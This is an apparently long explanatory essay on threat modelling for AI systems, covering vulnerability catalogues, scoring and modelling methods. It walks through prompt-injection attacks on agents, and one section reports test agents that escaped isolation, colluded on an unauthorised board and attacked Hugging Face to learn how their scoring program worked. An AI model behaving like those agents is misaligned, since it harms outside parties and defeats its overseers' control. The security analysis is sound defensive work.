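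That approach suits malicious code in a model file, since developers can change how their software loads the file. It suits a backdoor in the weights less well, because every application that uses the model inherits the backdoor, and an application's developer may be unable to remove it.

OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. A prompt injection against a hosted assistant might therefore never get a CVE number, which is another reason to distrust the low count of such attacks in OWASP's incident record.

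CWE has adapted more fully, because it describes types of weakness independent of any particular product. MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers prompt injection, and MITRE lets people assign real vulnerabilities to it. By November 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 vulnerabilities under this entry. That is few for the risk that OWASP ranks first, but the count probably depends on how people label flaws as well as on how many exist.

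MITRE classes prompt injection as a kind of command injection, an older weakness in which a program runs outside text as a command. The comparison is helpful, but the remedies for command injection don't work as well against prompt injection. CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1427*, a copy of MITRE's entry, advises developers to remove misleading or dangerous characters from users' input. This works against command injection, which depends on a few special characters, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence without any of them, such as "Please forward this file to the address below."

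### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 combines an impact score with an exploitability score, which is 8.22 multiplied by values for the attacker's location, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a victim has to do something. Suppose a stranger can attack a chatbot over the internet, with no complications, no account and no action by a victim. The exploitability score is

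8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9.

This is the highest possible value, the same whether the stranger extracts hidden instructions or floods the chatbot with questions that are expensive to answer. Complexity has only two levels, low and high, so the formula does not capture the difference between an injection that works every time and one that works in 2 per cent of attempts.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applied CVSS version 3.1 to systems built on language models and found no direct way to represent rising costs or agents caught in loops. Approximating them with the existing values gave quite different attacks similar exploitability scores. The paper describes version 4.0 as better suited to such systems. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes scores that change over time and impact measures designed for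 AI. Until something like that is in general use, a team can record the success rate and the cost per attack next to the CVSS score.

### Attacks that chain both kinds of weakness

A single attack can exploit a weakness in a model and then a conventional software weakness. vuln.today's *CWE 1427*, a page that collects vulnerability reports, has an October 2026 entry on MoviePilot, a program with an AI agent that browses the web. An attacker plants an instruction on a web page, and the agent follows it and calls a tool that runs any command on the computer with an administrator's rights. The site rates the flaw as high severity.

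If a team treats the whole chain as a single vulnerability, the chain is AI-specific under the replacement test, because a rule-based program would not follow the instruction. But the developers could also stop the attack by restricting the tool, without changing the model. The test is therefore more useful when a team applies it to each step separately.

An attack chain can also lead back to the model. In a survey of systems that combine several models, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues sketch a hypothetical attack that begins with a prompt injection. The injection triggers a bug in a software library, which makes the computer access certain memory rows repeatedly. This flips bits in the neighbouring rows, where the weights are stored, and the model starts to misclassify objects. If one team were responsible for the model and another for the servers, each might see only its own part of the attack,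 and both might miss that fixing the library bug would stop it.

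## Why no catalogue is complete, and how large the measured gaps are

A team that works through every entry in a catalogue learns which of those entries apply to its system, but it can't conclude that no other threat applies. Catalogues contain only attacks that somebody has found, documented or voted for. Between editions, suppliers introduce new components that make new attacks possible. Some threats exist only because of what an application is for and who uses it.

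This argument doesn't prove that a catalogue is incomplete for any particular system. A very simple system may face only familiar attacks, but its owners would have to examine the system to establish that, because the catalogue has no information about their system.

### Do broad classes leave nothing out?

A catalogue can't include an attack that nobody has thought of, whether the publisher relies on votes, published research or documented attacks. An attacker who discovers a profitable new attack also has good reason to keep it secret.

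A defender of catalogues could reply that a catalogue can cover every attack without listing each one, if its classes are broad enough. On this view, a list of confidentiality, integrity and availability is already complete, because any attack on an information system damages at least one of them.

There is some evidence that broad classes can cover every incident. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, proposes nine threat domains and tests them on 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025. All 133 fitted into these domains. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36, the supply chain for 7, and the other six domains together for 9.

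The taxonomy's fit to all 133 incidents is less impressive than it sounds, because broad enough classes can fit any incident. The misuse domain, for example, includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation campaigns and employees who use AI tools without approval. No single measure helps against all of these, so a team learns very little from being told it is exposed to "misuse". The test is also somewhat circular, because Huwyler had already used the same database to decide which threats to emphasise within each domain. The paper is also inconsistent about which failures were most common. Its methods section lists unreliable outputs and bias, while its results put misuse first.

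Even the broadest threat classes have had to be extended. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse to availability, integrity and privacy. Huwyler adds legal and reputational losses to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Cisco adds accountability. "Integrity" could instead be stretched to cover a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, but a broader term is less useful to an engineer deciding what to do.

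The objection is therefore correct about classification but doesn't matter for security, because a catalogue covers only the threats it names specifically enough to act on. At that level of detail, the lists become very long. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* divides 19 attacker objectives into 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. The next level down is procedures, the exact instructions and tools that attackers use. Cisco doesn't count these because it considers them too numerous and too quick to change for a full catalogue to be worthwhile.

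### How long prompt injection took to reach the catalogues

Prompt injection is a good case for measuring the delay because its public history has a fairly clear beginning. In September 2022, Twitter users took over a bot built on the language model GPT-3 by typing instructions to it. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack on 12 September. The security company Preamble says it privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI that May. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023.

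| Catalogue | Prompt injection enters | Months after September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | August 2023, in the first version | 11 |
| MITRE ATLAS | October 2023 | 13 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | January 2024 | 16 |
| MITRE's CWE | November 2024 | 26 |
| MITRE ATT&CK | October 2026 | 49 |

OWASP was the quickest to name prompt injection, but it had to start a new list to do so. Its older machine-learning list and Article 15(5) of the AI Act still don't name it.

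Companies released products during the delay. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and within days users extracted its hidden instructions through prompt injection. None of the catalogues in the table listed that attack at the time.

Prompt injection was hardly new, since it is a kind of command injection, which programmers had known about for decades. An engineer who understood command injection could have looked at a GPT-3 application in early 2022, noticed that instructions and user text shared one channel, and predicted the problem. Most "new" attacks on AI probably belong to some old class too.

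But she would have found the threat by analysing the application, and the usual remedies for command injection would not have been enough. Old classes are useful for working out what to ask about a new component, but not for answering those questions. It is also usually easier to classify an attack after somebody has demonstrated it.

Newer components have followed a similar pattern. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data, in November 2024. *MCP-38* (2026) presents a threat taxonomy for this protocol alone, which includes the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after the user has approved it. The paper finds that the rug pull falls under several entries in OWASP's agentic list but matches none of them precisely. Engineers can therefore classify the attack if they already know it, but they may never think of it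 from reading the entries alone.

*MCP-38* rates the coverage of four existing frameworks, and none gets better than "partial". The comparison is a little unfair because it includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is for organising risk management and isn't meant to list attacks, and leaves out ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2.

OWASP has kept adding lists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) mentions a Top 10 for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. OWASP was developing it in April 2026, about four months after publishing its Top 10 for agentic applications.

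ATLAS has grown for the same reason. Foundjem and colleagues used a copy with 52 techniques, not counting sub-techniques. Version 5.0.0 had 66 in September 2025, and according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, version 5.1.0 had 84 in November. Some of the increase may come from splitting old techniques, but much of it concerns tools and memory that few products had when MITRE started ATLAS.

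### Threats that come from the purpose and the users

Suppose a housing charity runs a chatbot that helps tenants with repairs and appointments. To make it easy to use, the charity lets people identify themselves with a name and date of birth. A violent man looking for his former wife knows both. He poses as her and asks when and at which office the next appointment is, and the chatbot answers correctly.

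He hasn't poisoned any data or injected a prompt, and the model has done exactly what the charity wants it to do for tenants. OWASP's entry on sensitive information disclosure nominally covers the event, but the charity can't learn from it that an appointment time is sensitive. For most people who book a plumber, it isn't. The charity's staff know it is sensitive here because, unlike OWASP, they know that some of the tenants are hiding from somebody.

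The asset may be just as specific to the application. In one incident that Foundjem and colleagues collected, poachers got past a high-tech security system at a South African game park and killed four rhinos. The study reasonably classifies this as evading a model, but a park planning its defences also needs information that no general catalogue of attacks on AI could supply, such as what poachers can find out about the rangers' routines and how long a ranger takes to reach a fence after an alarm.

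Ordinary software has this problem too. Customers have long abused return policies and discount codes in online shops without breaking the software, and security testers call such weaknesses business logic flaws. One could argue that such a familiar gap is not a defect specific to AI catalogues.

That is true, but the argument doesn't depend on the gap being unique to AI. A charity with an ordinary web form could have made the same mistake about dates of birth. AI teams can therefore borrow existing methods, such as going through each function and asking who would gain from using it dishonestly.

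Language models do make this review harder in one respect. The charity could list every request a web form accepts, because the form's designers wrote each one, but it can't do that for a chatbot, which accepts any sentence. The man might ask which offices are open on Thursdays, then whether "I" usually go to the one in the north, and work out the answer from the replies.

### What the mapping studies counted

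Several groups have compared catalogues with one another or with collections of attacks. The most ambitious study is the one by Foundjem and colleagues, who asked which threats were missing from ATLAS. Their collection of 93 threats came from three sources:

- 26 documented cases from ATLAS
- 12 incidents from the AI Incident Database
- 55 threats from research papers

The team started with 14 well-known studies and had a language model write a search query. The search returned 4,820 articles, and the team picked 300 at random. GPT-4o then extracted the attack techniques, the vulnerabilities and the development stages they affect. The team concluded that ATLAS leaves out many threats, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, leaks of memorised training data, and "preference-guided" attacks. In the last of these, the attacker repeatedly asks the model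 to compare two versions of a prompt or image and uses its answers to improve the next attempt.

Only the last of these seems clearly new. *Securing AI Systems*, the 2025 guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches model extraction and training data leaks to the existing ATLAS techniques "Extract ML Model" and "LLM Data Leakage".

The same problem affects the 26 attack scenarios that Foundjem and colleagues present as absent from ATLAS, 12 of which come from the incident database and 14 from the papers they started with. They describe every scenario using technique names that ATLAS already contained, such as "Craft Adversarial Data" and "LLM Prompt Injection: Direct", so a defender who had read ATLAS would already have known the methods. ATLAS lacked case studies of these events, which the team itself suggests adding.

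Some of the incidents don't belong in the comparison. One is the theft of about $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on a blockchain. The thief exploited an error in ordinary program code, and the fund had no AI model to attack. In another, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice to rob a bank. They used AI to carry out the attack, whereas ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems.

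The 93 items also seem to be of different kinds, so they shouldn't be added together. The 55 from research papers appear to be techniques, because the results section reports exactly 55 techniques from the literature, while the other 38 are events. The extraction also looks careless in places, because the study gives several threats "ATLAS" numbers such as EXF-T1041, although ATLAS's technique numbers begin with AML. Two security professionals checked how the team had assigned vulnerabilities to stages and layers of a system, and agreed closely, but that check doesn't establish that a threat was missing from ATLAS.

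An earlier version of the study shows how much depends on selection. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, asked almost the same question and used 60 cases from the AI Incident Database. Three years later, with a much larger database and 254 search results to choose from, the number was 12. The world hadn't become five times safer. The researchers had chosen differently. (The 2022 total is also off by one: Tidjon and Khomh give it as 89, but their three sources add up to 88.)

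*Securing AI Systems* offers a smaller and cleaner comparison. Its authors began with their own list of attack types and looked for each in ATLAS and in NIST AI 100-2. They found no ATLAS counterpart for five:

| Attack type | What the attacker does | Counterpart in NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out an unknown fact about a person in the training data from facts already known | Reconstruction |
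| Property inference | Learns something about the training data as a whole | Property inference |
| Prompt stealing | Works out the prompt behind a model's output | Data extraction |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further to remove its safety restrictions | None |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in memory through repeated access to nearby rows | Model extraction |

Only adversarial fine-tuning was missing from both catalogues, and only ATLAS had a match for malicious code in model files. A team that used both would therefore have missed much less than a team that used either alone, at least measured against this list. However, "model extraction" is a weak match for Rowhammer. Flipping bits can help a thief copy a model, but it can also change the model's answers, and the label would not remind anyone of that.

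These five gaps date from 2025, and MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. The additions that MITRE, Zenity and others announced between September 2025 and early 2026 mostly concern agents, and none of those described earlier matches any of the five types. This is only weak evidence that the gaps remain. A team that offers fine-tuning to customers, for example, should search the current release for adversarial fine-tuning before repeating that ATLAS omits it.

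Such comparisons go out of date quickly. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November survey of security for models that companies offer over the internet, still uses the numbering of OWASP's 2025 list, three months after OWASP replaced it. It also uses an older name, "LLM Meta Prompt Extraction", for an ATLAS technique. Even threats that the catalogues do list can go unaddressed. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list the abuse of computing resources as a risk, yet none of the defences that the survey analysed deals with it.

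Cisco's comparison needs more caution, because Cisco sells security products and was promoting its own framework. It scored catalogues on seven dimensions, and only Cisco's framework got "Yes" on all seven. That isn't surprising, because the dimensions largely repeat the principles Cisco used to design the framework. Two of the scores also look wrong. Cisco gave ATLAS a "No" for agents and tools in December 2025, three months after MITRE had added techniques for both. It also gave OWASP a "No" for systems that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, but *Securing AI Systems* says OWASP's 2025 LLM list includes concerns about such systems.

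### Why these counts are not a miss rate

Foundjem and colleagues took 26 of their 93 threats from ATLAS. Many of the other 67 also match techniques in ATLAS, so the share taken from elsewhere, 72 per cent, doesn't measure how much ATLAS misses.

A miss rate for one system would be

number of relevant threats that the catalogue omits ÷ number of all relevant threats.

Nobody can calculate what share of the relevant threats a catalogue misses, because nobody has a complete list of those threats. A team that had one wouldn't need the catalogue. The studies instead measure gaps against the threats their researchers collected, and these samples are likely to over-represent omissions because the researchers were looking for them.

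The percentage also depends on how finely the paper divides the attacks. *Securing AI Systems* has eleven main types, one of which has six subtypes. If each subtype counts separately, ATLAS lacks five of 16 types, or 31 per cent. If only main types count, ATLAS lacks three of eleven, or 27 per cent, because attribute and property inference fall within a larger type that it partly covers. The difference is small here, but a different division could make it large.

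Partial matches affect measured coverage even more. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) tests its taxonomy for auditing AI systems against twelve risk areas that NIST defined for generative AI. The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partially, and had nothing on intellectual property. Its coverage was 58 per cent, or 92 per cent if partial matches count. The developers chose to admit the gap rather than claim a weak match, which is more useful to an auditor than either percentage.

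*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* also explains why the direction of a comparison matters. Researchers who look for each of their own categories in other catalogues can't discover a category they lack. To find one, they have to start from another catalogue's full list and check each entry against their own. Neither direction reveals a threat missing from both lists.

Finally, the studies count threats in general, but a team needs to know about the threats to its own system. Prompt stealing is irrelevant to the company whose email filter has no prompts, while attribute inference may matter a great deal to a hospital. The same catalogue could have a miss rate of zero for one and a high miss rate for the other.

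### An estimate from the overlap of two lists

Capture-recapture is a well-known method for estimating how many things remain uncounted. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many errors remain in a program after two people have reviewed it separately.

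Two threat catalogues can play the part of the two catches. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one lists 40 threats, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both. The first catalogue contains 20 of the second one's 30 threats, which is two-thirds. If it also contains two-thirds of all threats, then 40 is two-thirds of the total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the catalogues name 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different threats, so about 10 are on neither.

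The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make a threat any more or less likely to be on the other. Real catalogues don't meet this condition because their publishers read the same papers, study the same incidents and consult each other's work.

Suppose there are really 100 threats, but only 50 have ever appeared in a paper, and both publishers choose only from those 50. If they choose independently, the first list of 40 contains four-fifths of the published threats, so it should contain about four-fifths of the second list's 30, which is 24. The estimate is then

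40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the two lists name 46 different threats, so the method estimates that about four are missing, but the actual number is 54. The estimate is quite accurate for published threats but leaves out all the unpublished ones, which are the ones a team would most like to know about.

Publishers can also cause the opposite error, an overestimate, by dividing threats between lists. OWASP deliberately put components and agents on separate lists. If two lists of 40 and 30 threats shared only five for this reason, the estimated total would be 240, even though the small overlap would not be evidence of undiscovered attacks.

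Catalogues also divide threats at different levels of detail, so a reviewer has to decide which entries match. One catalogue may have a single entry for model poisoning where another lists several steps, and the rug pull is spread across several of OWASP's agentic entries. The table shows how the reviewer's strictness changes the result for the same two lists.

| Entries that the reviewer accepts as matches | Estimated total | Threats on at least one list | Estimated missing |
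|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48 | 45 | 3 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |

A lenient reviewer would report that the catalogues are nearly complete, and a strict one that they miss two-fifths of all threats. The difference comes from how strictly they judge coverage, not from anything they have discovered about attackers. The number of threats also keeps growing as new components are introduced, unlike the number of fish in a short study, which stays roughly fixed.

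A low estimate doesn't show that a real catalogue is nearly complete, because shared sources probably matter most in practice and they push the estimate down. A high estimate would be worth investigating, but the reviewer should first check whether it comes from strict matching or from lists that cover different subjects.

### When the attacker was the system itself

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but between 11 and 13 July many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

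In an investigation published in August, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked, which METR considered a better explanation than an attempt to steal the answers.

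For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion in most respects. An outsider got into its computers, and whether the outsider was a person made little difference to the defence. Threat models usually cover attacks on a system, but OpenAI needed one that covered attacks its own system might make on others.

The catalogues available that July had some places for this, but none was a very good fit.

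| Catalogue | Closest place | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Rogue agents | The name covers the event but doesn't suggest that agents might cooperate or attack an outside company |
| OWASP LLM Top 10, 2025 edition | Excessive Agency | It concerns permissions the developer grants, and these agents went beyond theirs |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No good place | It sorts attacks on AI systems by an attacker's goals and knowledge, and leaves out accidental failures |
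| MITRE ATLAS | Breaking out of an isolated environment through an agent's tools | It describes the method but presupposes an adversary who is using the agent |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Ordinary intrusion techniques | They help to describe what happened to Hugging Face and give OpenAI little help in preventing it |
| Cisco's framework | Collusion between agents | It covers the cooperation, but not the reason for it |

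The AI Act's "unauthorised third parties" don't help either, since an agent is hardly a third party to itself.

The catalogues did include the general danger. OWASP had listed rogue agents seven months earlier, and Cisco had named collusion at about the same time. A test team that had read both would have had good reason to ask whether its agents could leave the environment or communicate with each other.

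The catalogues couldn't have included the motive, because it came from the design of the test. OpenAI had a large number of agents with hacking skills, and a program scored them on whether they succeeded. Anyone being scored has an interest in how the scoring works. In a threat model of the test, the team could have treated the scoring program as an asset, asked who would gain from learning about it, and listed the agents as possible attackers. This is much easier to see afterwards, but it follows from facts about the test that OpenAI had in July 2026 and the publishers of the catalogues did not.

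## Building a threat model for one application

In application-specific threat modelling, a team derives threats from its own system's components, users, purpose and surroundings, then checks catalogues for anything it has overlooked. This lets the team use what it already knows. OpenAI, for example, knew how it scored its agents, and the housing charity's staff knew that some tenants were in hiding.

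The charity would not have a threat model for its chatbot if it only copied OWASP's LLM list, deleted the entries that seemed irrelevant and put the chatbot's name at the top, though the document might look like one. A reader can spot such a document by asking which facts about the system each threat depends on. "Prompt injection applies" depends only on the chatbot containing a language model. "A former partner who knows a tenant's date of birth asks for her next appointment" depends on how tenants log in, what the chatbot can look up and who the tenants are, so the threat would change if the charity changed the login.

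Some threats will start as catalogue entries, which is fine if the team works out who would carry out each attack on this system, and how. But if every threat starts that way, the threat model will omit any threat that isn't in the catalogue.

### From description to review

Published procedures differ mainly in where they stop. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) has five steps, from setting security objectives to identifying vulnerabilities. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) has seven and continues to controls and financial losses. The OWASP AI Exchange also covers who is responsible for each threat. Combining these with Shostack's four questions gives roughly the following procedure.

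1. Describe what the system does, for whom, and what it must never do. The charity's chatbot books repairs and appointments for tenants. It must never help anyone to locate a tenant.
2. Draw how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, and mark the trust boundaries. Von der Assen and colleagues advise including data collection even when a supplier trained the model, because an attack at that stage can still reach the finished product.
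3. List the assets, including those of people outside the organisation. For the charity these include tenants' safety as well as its own budget.
4. List the possible attackers, what each could gain, and what each knows and can reach. The list should include the model. nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an article from the security company NCC Group, points out that a model can be an asset, a control or a threat actor.
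5. Go through each element of the diagram and each function, and ask what each attacker could do with it. Write every threat as a sentence that names the attacker, the vulnerability and the asset.
6. Compare the result with one or more catalogues. For each entry, point to a threat that already covers it, add a new threat, or write down why the entry doesn't apply.
7. Rank the threats, choose a response to each and name the person responsible. If only a supplier can act, ask the supplier for evidence that it has done so.
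8. Test the controls and record the residual risk.
9. Decide which events will trigger a review.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters because people who have just read a list of ten risks will probably think of those ten. A team with no security experience may need a catalogue earlier, but it can still spend an hour on the functions first.

Step 9 is necessary because, as Mauri and Damiani point out, nobody's first list can include every way a model might fail. The system also keeps changing, and OWASP AI Exchange warns that a new model, prompt, document source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence. A new group of users should also trigger a review.

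The reasons a team writes down in step 6 make good triggers. In one OWASP AI Exchange example, a company using an agent worries only about leaks of sensitive data. If the agent has no way to send data to an attacker, the company doesn't have to treat indirect prompt injection as a risk. That conclusion holds until someone adds a feature that emails a summary of each conversation. If the team has recorded "does not apply, because the agent cannot send anything", whoever adds the feature can see which decision to reopen.

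### How the main methods generate threats

The main methods are similar in the early steps and differ most in step 5. STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani, adapts STRIDE to machine learning. ThreatFinderAI, a tool built by von der Assen and colleagues, looks up threats for each asset. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, which McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues published in 2020 for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, provides a ready-made analysis. OWASP AI Exchange uses a series of questions. MAESTRO, a framework for agents that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides a system into layers.

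| Method | How the team arrives at threats | A kind it tends to find | A kind it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI | It asks how each asset could fail | Changes to data between collection and training | Correct answers that reach the wrong person |
| ThreatFinderAI | It marks assets on a diagram, and the tool retrieves catalogued threats | Known attacks on parts that the team hadn't thought of as targets | Attacks through parts that the team considers unimportant |
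| Berryville analysis | It works through the risks of nine generic components | Design faults, such as a model that learns from its own output | Attacks that use the surrounding product's tools and permissions |
| OWASP AI Exchange | It answers questions about its situation | Threats that depend on who trains and runs the model | Attacks on ordinary assets, such as a customer database |
| MAESTRO | It examines seven layers and the connections between them | Attacks that start in one layer and do harm in another | Abuse of a function that works as intended |

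**Failures of assets.** STRIDE-AI starts with failure mode and effects analysis, in which the team writes down what each asset is for, how it could fail and what would follow. Mauri and Damiani supply prompts, such as what the asset must not do, what has gone wrong with it before and how someone could misuse it. The team then matches each failure to one of six security properties, and each property to the STRIDE threat that violates it.

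Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, the original 2021 version of their paper, redefine the six properties for machine learning. A model has availability, for instance, if it computes useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise. The definition of confidentiality is more technical. Let F be a model trained on a data set f. Remove one record e, put a random record r in its place, and train a second model F′ on

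f − {e} + {r}.

The data set is confidential if an observer can learn no more about a person from a model trained with that person's record than from one trained without it. A model that classifies each new case by copying the label of the most similar training example fails this test, because the model contains its training data.

Their main example is a solar energy company that predicts equipment failures. Sensors send readings to a device that signs them digitally, the company's platform adds labels, and a separate platform trains the model on the labelled data. An attacker who wants to tamper with the training data could inject false readings or change the labels on real ones. The signatures are a good defence against false readings, but they don't protect the labels, which the company adds after the device has signed the data. A team that started from a catalogue entry called "data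 poisoning" might well have concluded that the signatures were enough.

Mauri and Damiani then rank the threats with DREAD, which averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. For the training data, spoofing gets

(5 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7) / 5 = 4.0

and tampering gets

(7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4.

If another expert rated the damage from tampering at 4 instead of 7, its average would fall to 3.8 and the order would reverse. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and use them only for a quick first assessment.

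The charity's chatbot shows what STRIDE-AI can miss. Under STRIDE-AI's definition, a model preserves confidentiality if using it exposes only its input and output. The appointment time is the output, so the chatbot meets this definition. The method also requires that only authorised people can use the model. That would help if the team also asked whether a name and date of birth are enough to prove someone's identity.

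**Lookup by asset.** In ThreatFinderAI, the user draws the system using a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. Each symbol has a category, such as data or model, which the tool uses to search three catalogues: ATLAS, OWASP AI Exchange and one from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The user also chooses a key asset and a security goal, and the tool highlights the threats to them.

Von der Assen and colleagues tried this with a firm that gives legal advice and wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose confidentiality of customer data as its goal. The tool found ten assets in the diagram and displayed the four relevant to that goal. It listed six threats to customer data. The firm's architect excluded attacks during model development, which left three. The firm already knew about one of these, theft from its existing customer database. The other two to examine were a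 leak through the prompt and sensitive data in the output.

This produces a short list quickly, but it led the architect to set aside the case files because they came from an outside service and were not critical to the company. Indirect prompt injection enters through text from outside. If the model could read several customers' records, an instruction in a case file might make it copy one customer's details into another's letter. An employee reads each letter before it goes out but might not notice. A team that filters by asset value will tend to overlook low-value assets that give an attacker a good way in.

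ThreatFinderAI also estimates the losses that remain after controls, by simulating how often an event happens and what it costs. For customers leaving after a data leak, the estimates were zero to five events in ten years at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. Multiplying the midpoints gives a rough check:

2.5 × 300,000 = 750,000 francs.

The tool's middle estimate was about 1.8 million. Von der Assen and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they concede that nobody can prove such estimates correct because data on AI risks is lacking. A team using the simulation should do the same rough check before showing the result to a manager.

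**Ready-made analysis.** McGraw and colleagues describe a generic machine-learning system with nine components, from raw data to outputs, and list 78 risks, most of them under a component. An engineer matches the parts of a real system to these components and considers the risks of each. McGraw and colleagues demonstrate the matching on Google's translation model, but not the risk analysis. Their list is a catalogue arranged around a diagram. They offer it as a head start and say that each design deserves its own analysis.

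Many of the risks can arise without an attacker. One is a feedback loop, in which a model's output becomes its later input. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that this happened to Google's translation service when it learnt from web pages it had translated itself. Another risk is misleading information attached to the data. If all the dog pictures are professional photographs and the cat pictures come from social media, a model may learn to tell them apart by image resolution. An attacker could exploit either fault, so both are worth finding even for a team concerned only with attacks.

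In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack welcomes the analysis but finds the list hard to use. Some risks overlap, such as data confidentiality and insecure data storage, and the list mixes attackers' actions with accidents and legal consequences. He also notes that the analysis doesn't cover data flows between components. He thinks covering them would have reduced the overlap but made the list more repetitive. He concludes that it is an analysis and not yet an analytic tool, though someone could build a tool around it. In January 2024 the institute (BIML) published a version for large language models.

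**Questions about the situation.** OWASP AI Exchange has the team answer questions such as who trains the model, who runs it and whether the system adds documents or stored memories to the input. The charity rents a finished model that a supplier hosts, so it should consider whether somebody poisoned the model before delivery, and should ask the supplier how it protects the running model. If the charity ran the model, the charity would have to protect it. The chatbot adds tenants' records to the input, so the charity also has to consider whether those records could be leaked or manipulated. Every team has to consider attacks that use up computing resources.

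The questions also help rule out threats. If the training data isn't sensitive, for example, nobody needs to prevent attackers from reconstructing it. OWASP AI Exchange reports many cases of organisations defending against threats that effectively didn't matter to them.

The method deliberately covers only assets specific to AI, such as training data, prompts and the model, and refers teams elsewhere for the rest. The charity's appointment calendar is an ordinary database, so a team could answer every question correctly and never consider the former husband. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* found that conventional security incidents are more common than AI-specific ones, so this limit matters.

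MAESTRO's seven layers are the underlying model, data operations, the framework that lets the agent plan and call tools, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. The team looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. For example, an attacker could target the assistant that reads email and issues refunds by putting an instruction in the data layer, in an email, that makes the framework call the refund tool.

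The evaluation layer might also have led OpenAI to examine its scoring program. But the layers describe how a vendor builds an agent, so they are less useful for identifying what customers may want from it. The customer who knows that refunds under fifty euros need no receipt can exploit that rule without attacking any layer.

### What experiments have measured

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) observed 57 final-year master's students using STRIDE. They analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, which involved no AI. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams worked from about 50 pages of documentation. Each team drew a data-flow diagram and consulted STRIDE's threat trees, which break its six categories into concrete threats. Two experts then assessed the teams' reports.

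The average team found 21.1 correct threats, overlooked 38.7 and reported 4.9 that were wrong. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of applicable threats that the team found. From the average counts,

precision = 21.1 / (21.1 + 4.9) ≈ 0.81

recall = 21.1 / (21.1 + 38.7) ≈ 0.35.

Scandariato and colleagues averaged the teams' individual scores, which gave a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.36. In the third year, four more teams analysed a more elaborate version of the system and achieved similar precision (0.76) and recall (0.31).

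The low recall is a problem for catalogues as well as for threat modelling, because having a list does not guarantee that people will work through it. The experts counted a threat as overlooked if it was in the threat trees, applied to the system and did not appear in the report, so the recall figure does not cover threats that were missing from the trees. The students had those trees and still left out nearly two-thirds of the applicable threats. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of threats in the trees overwhelmed the students, since the tree for denial of service alone has 20 end points.

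Von der Assen and colleagues tested their method on an AI system, a healthcare platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts first identified 44 threats without the tool, ThreatFinderAI. Seven people with no security background then used it to model the same platform, and the experts compared the results. Four of the seven found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and, to the researchers' surprise, a pharmacist. The paper's claim that participants identified "all potential threats" is therefore overstated.

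The result is also less impressive than it looks, because the tool's 96 threats included all 44 from the experts. A user who accepted everything in it would have perfect recall but a precision of only 44 / 96, about 46 per cent. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats the participants included, although they say users still had to discard some. No comparable group of non-experts worked without the tool, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the tool helped.

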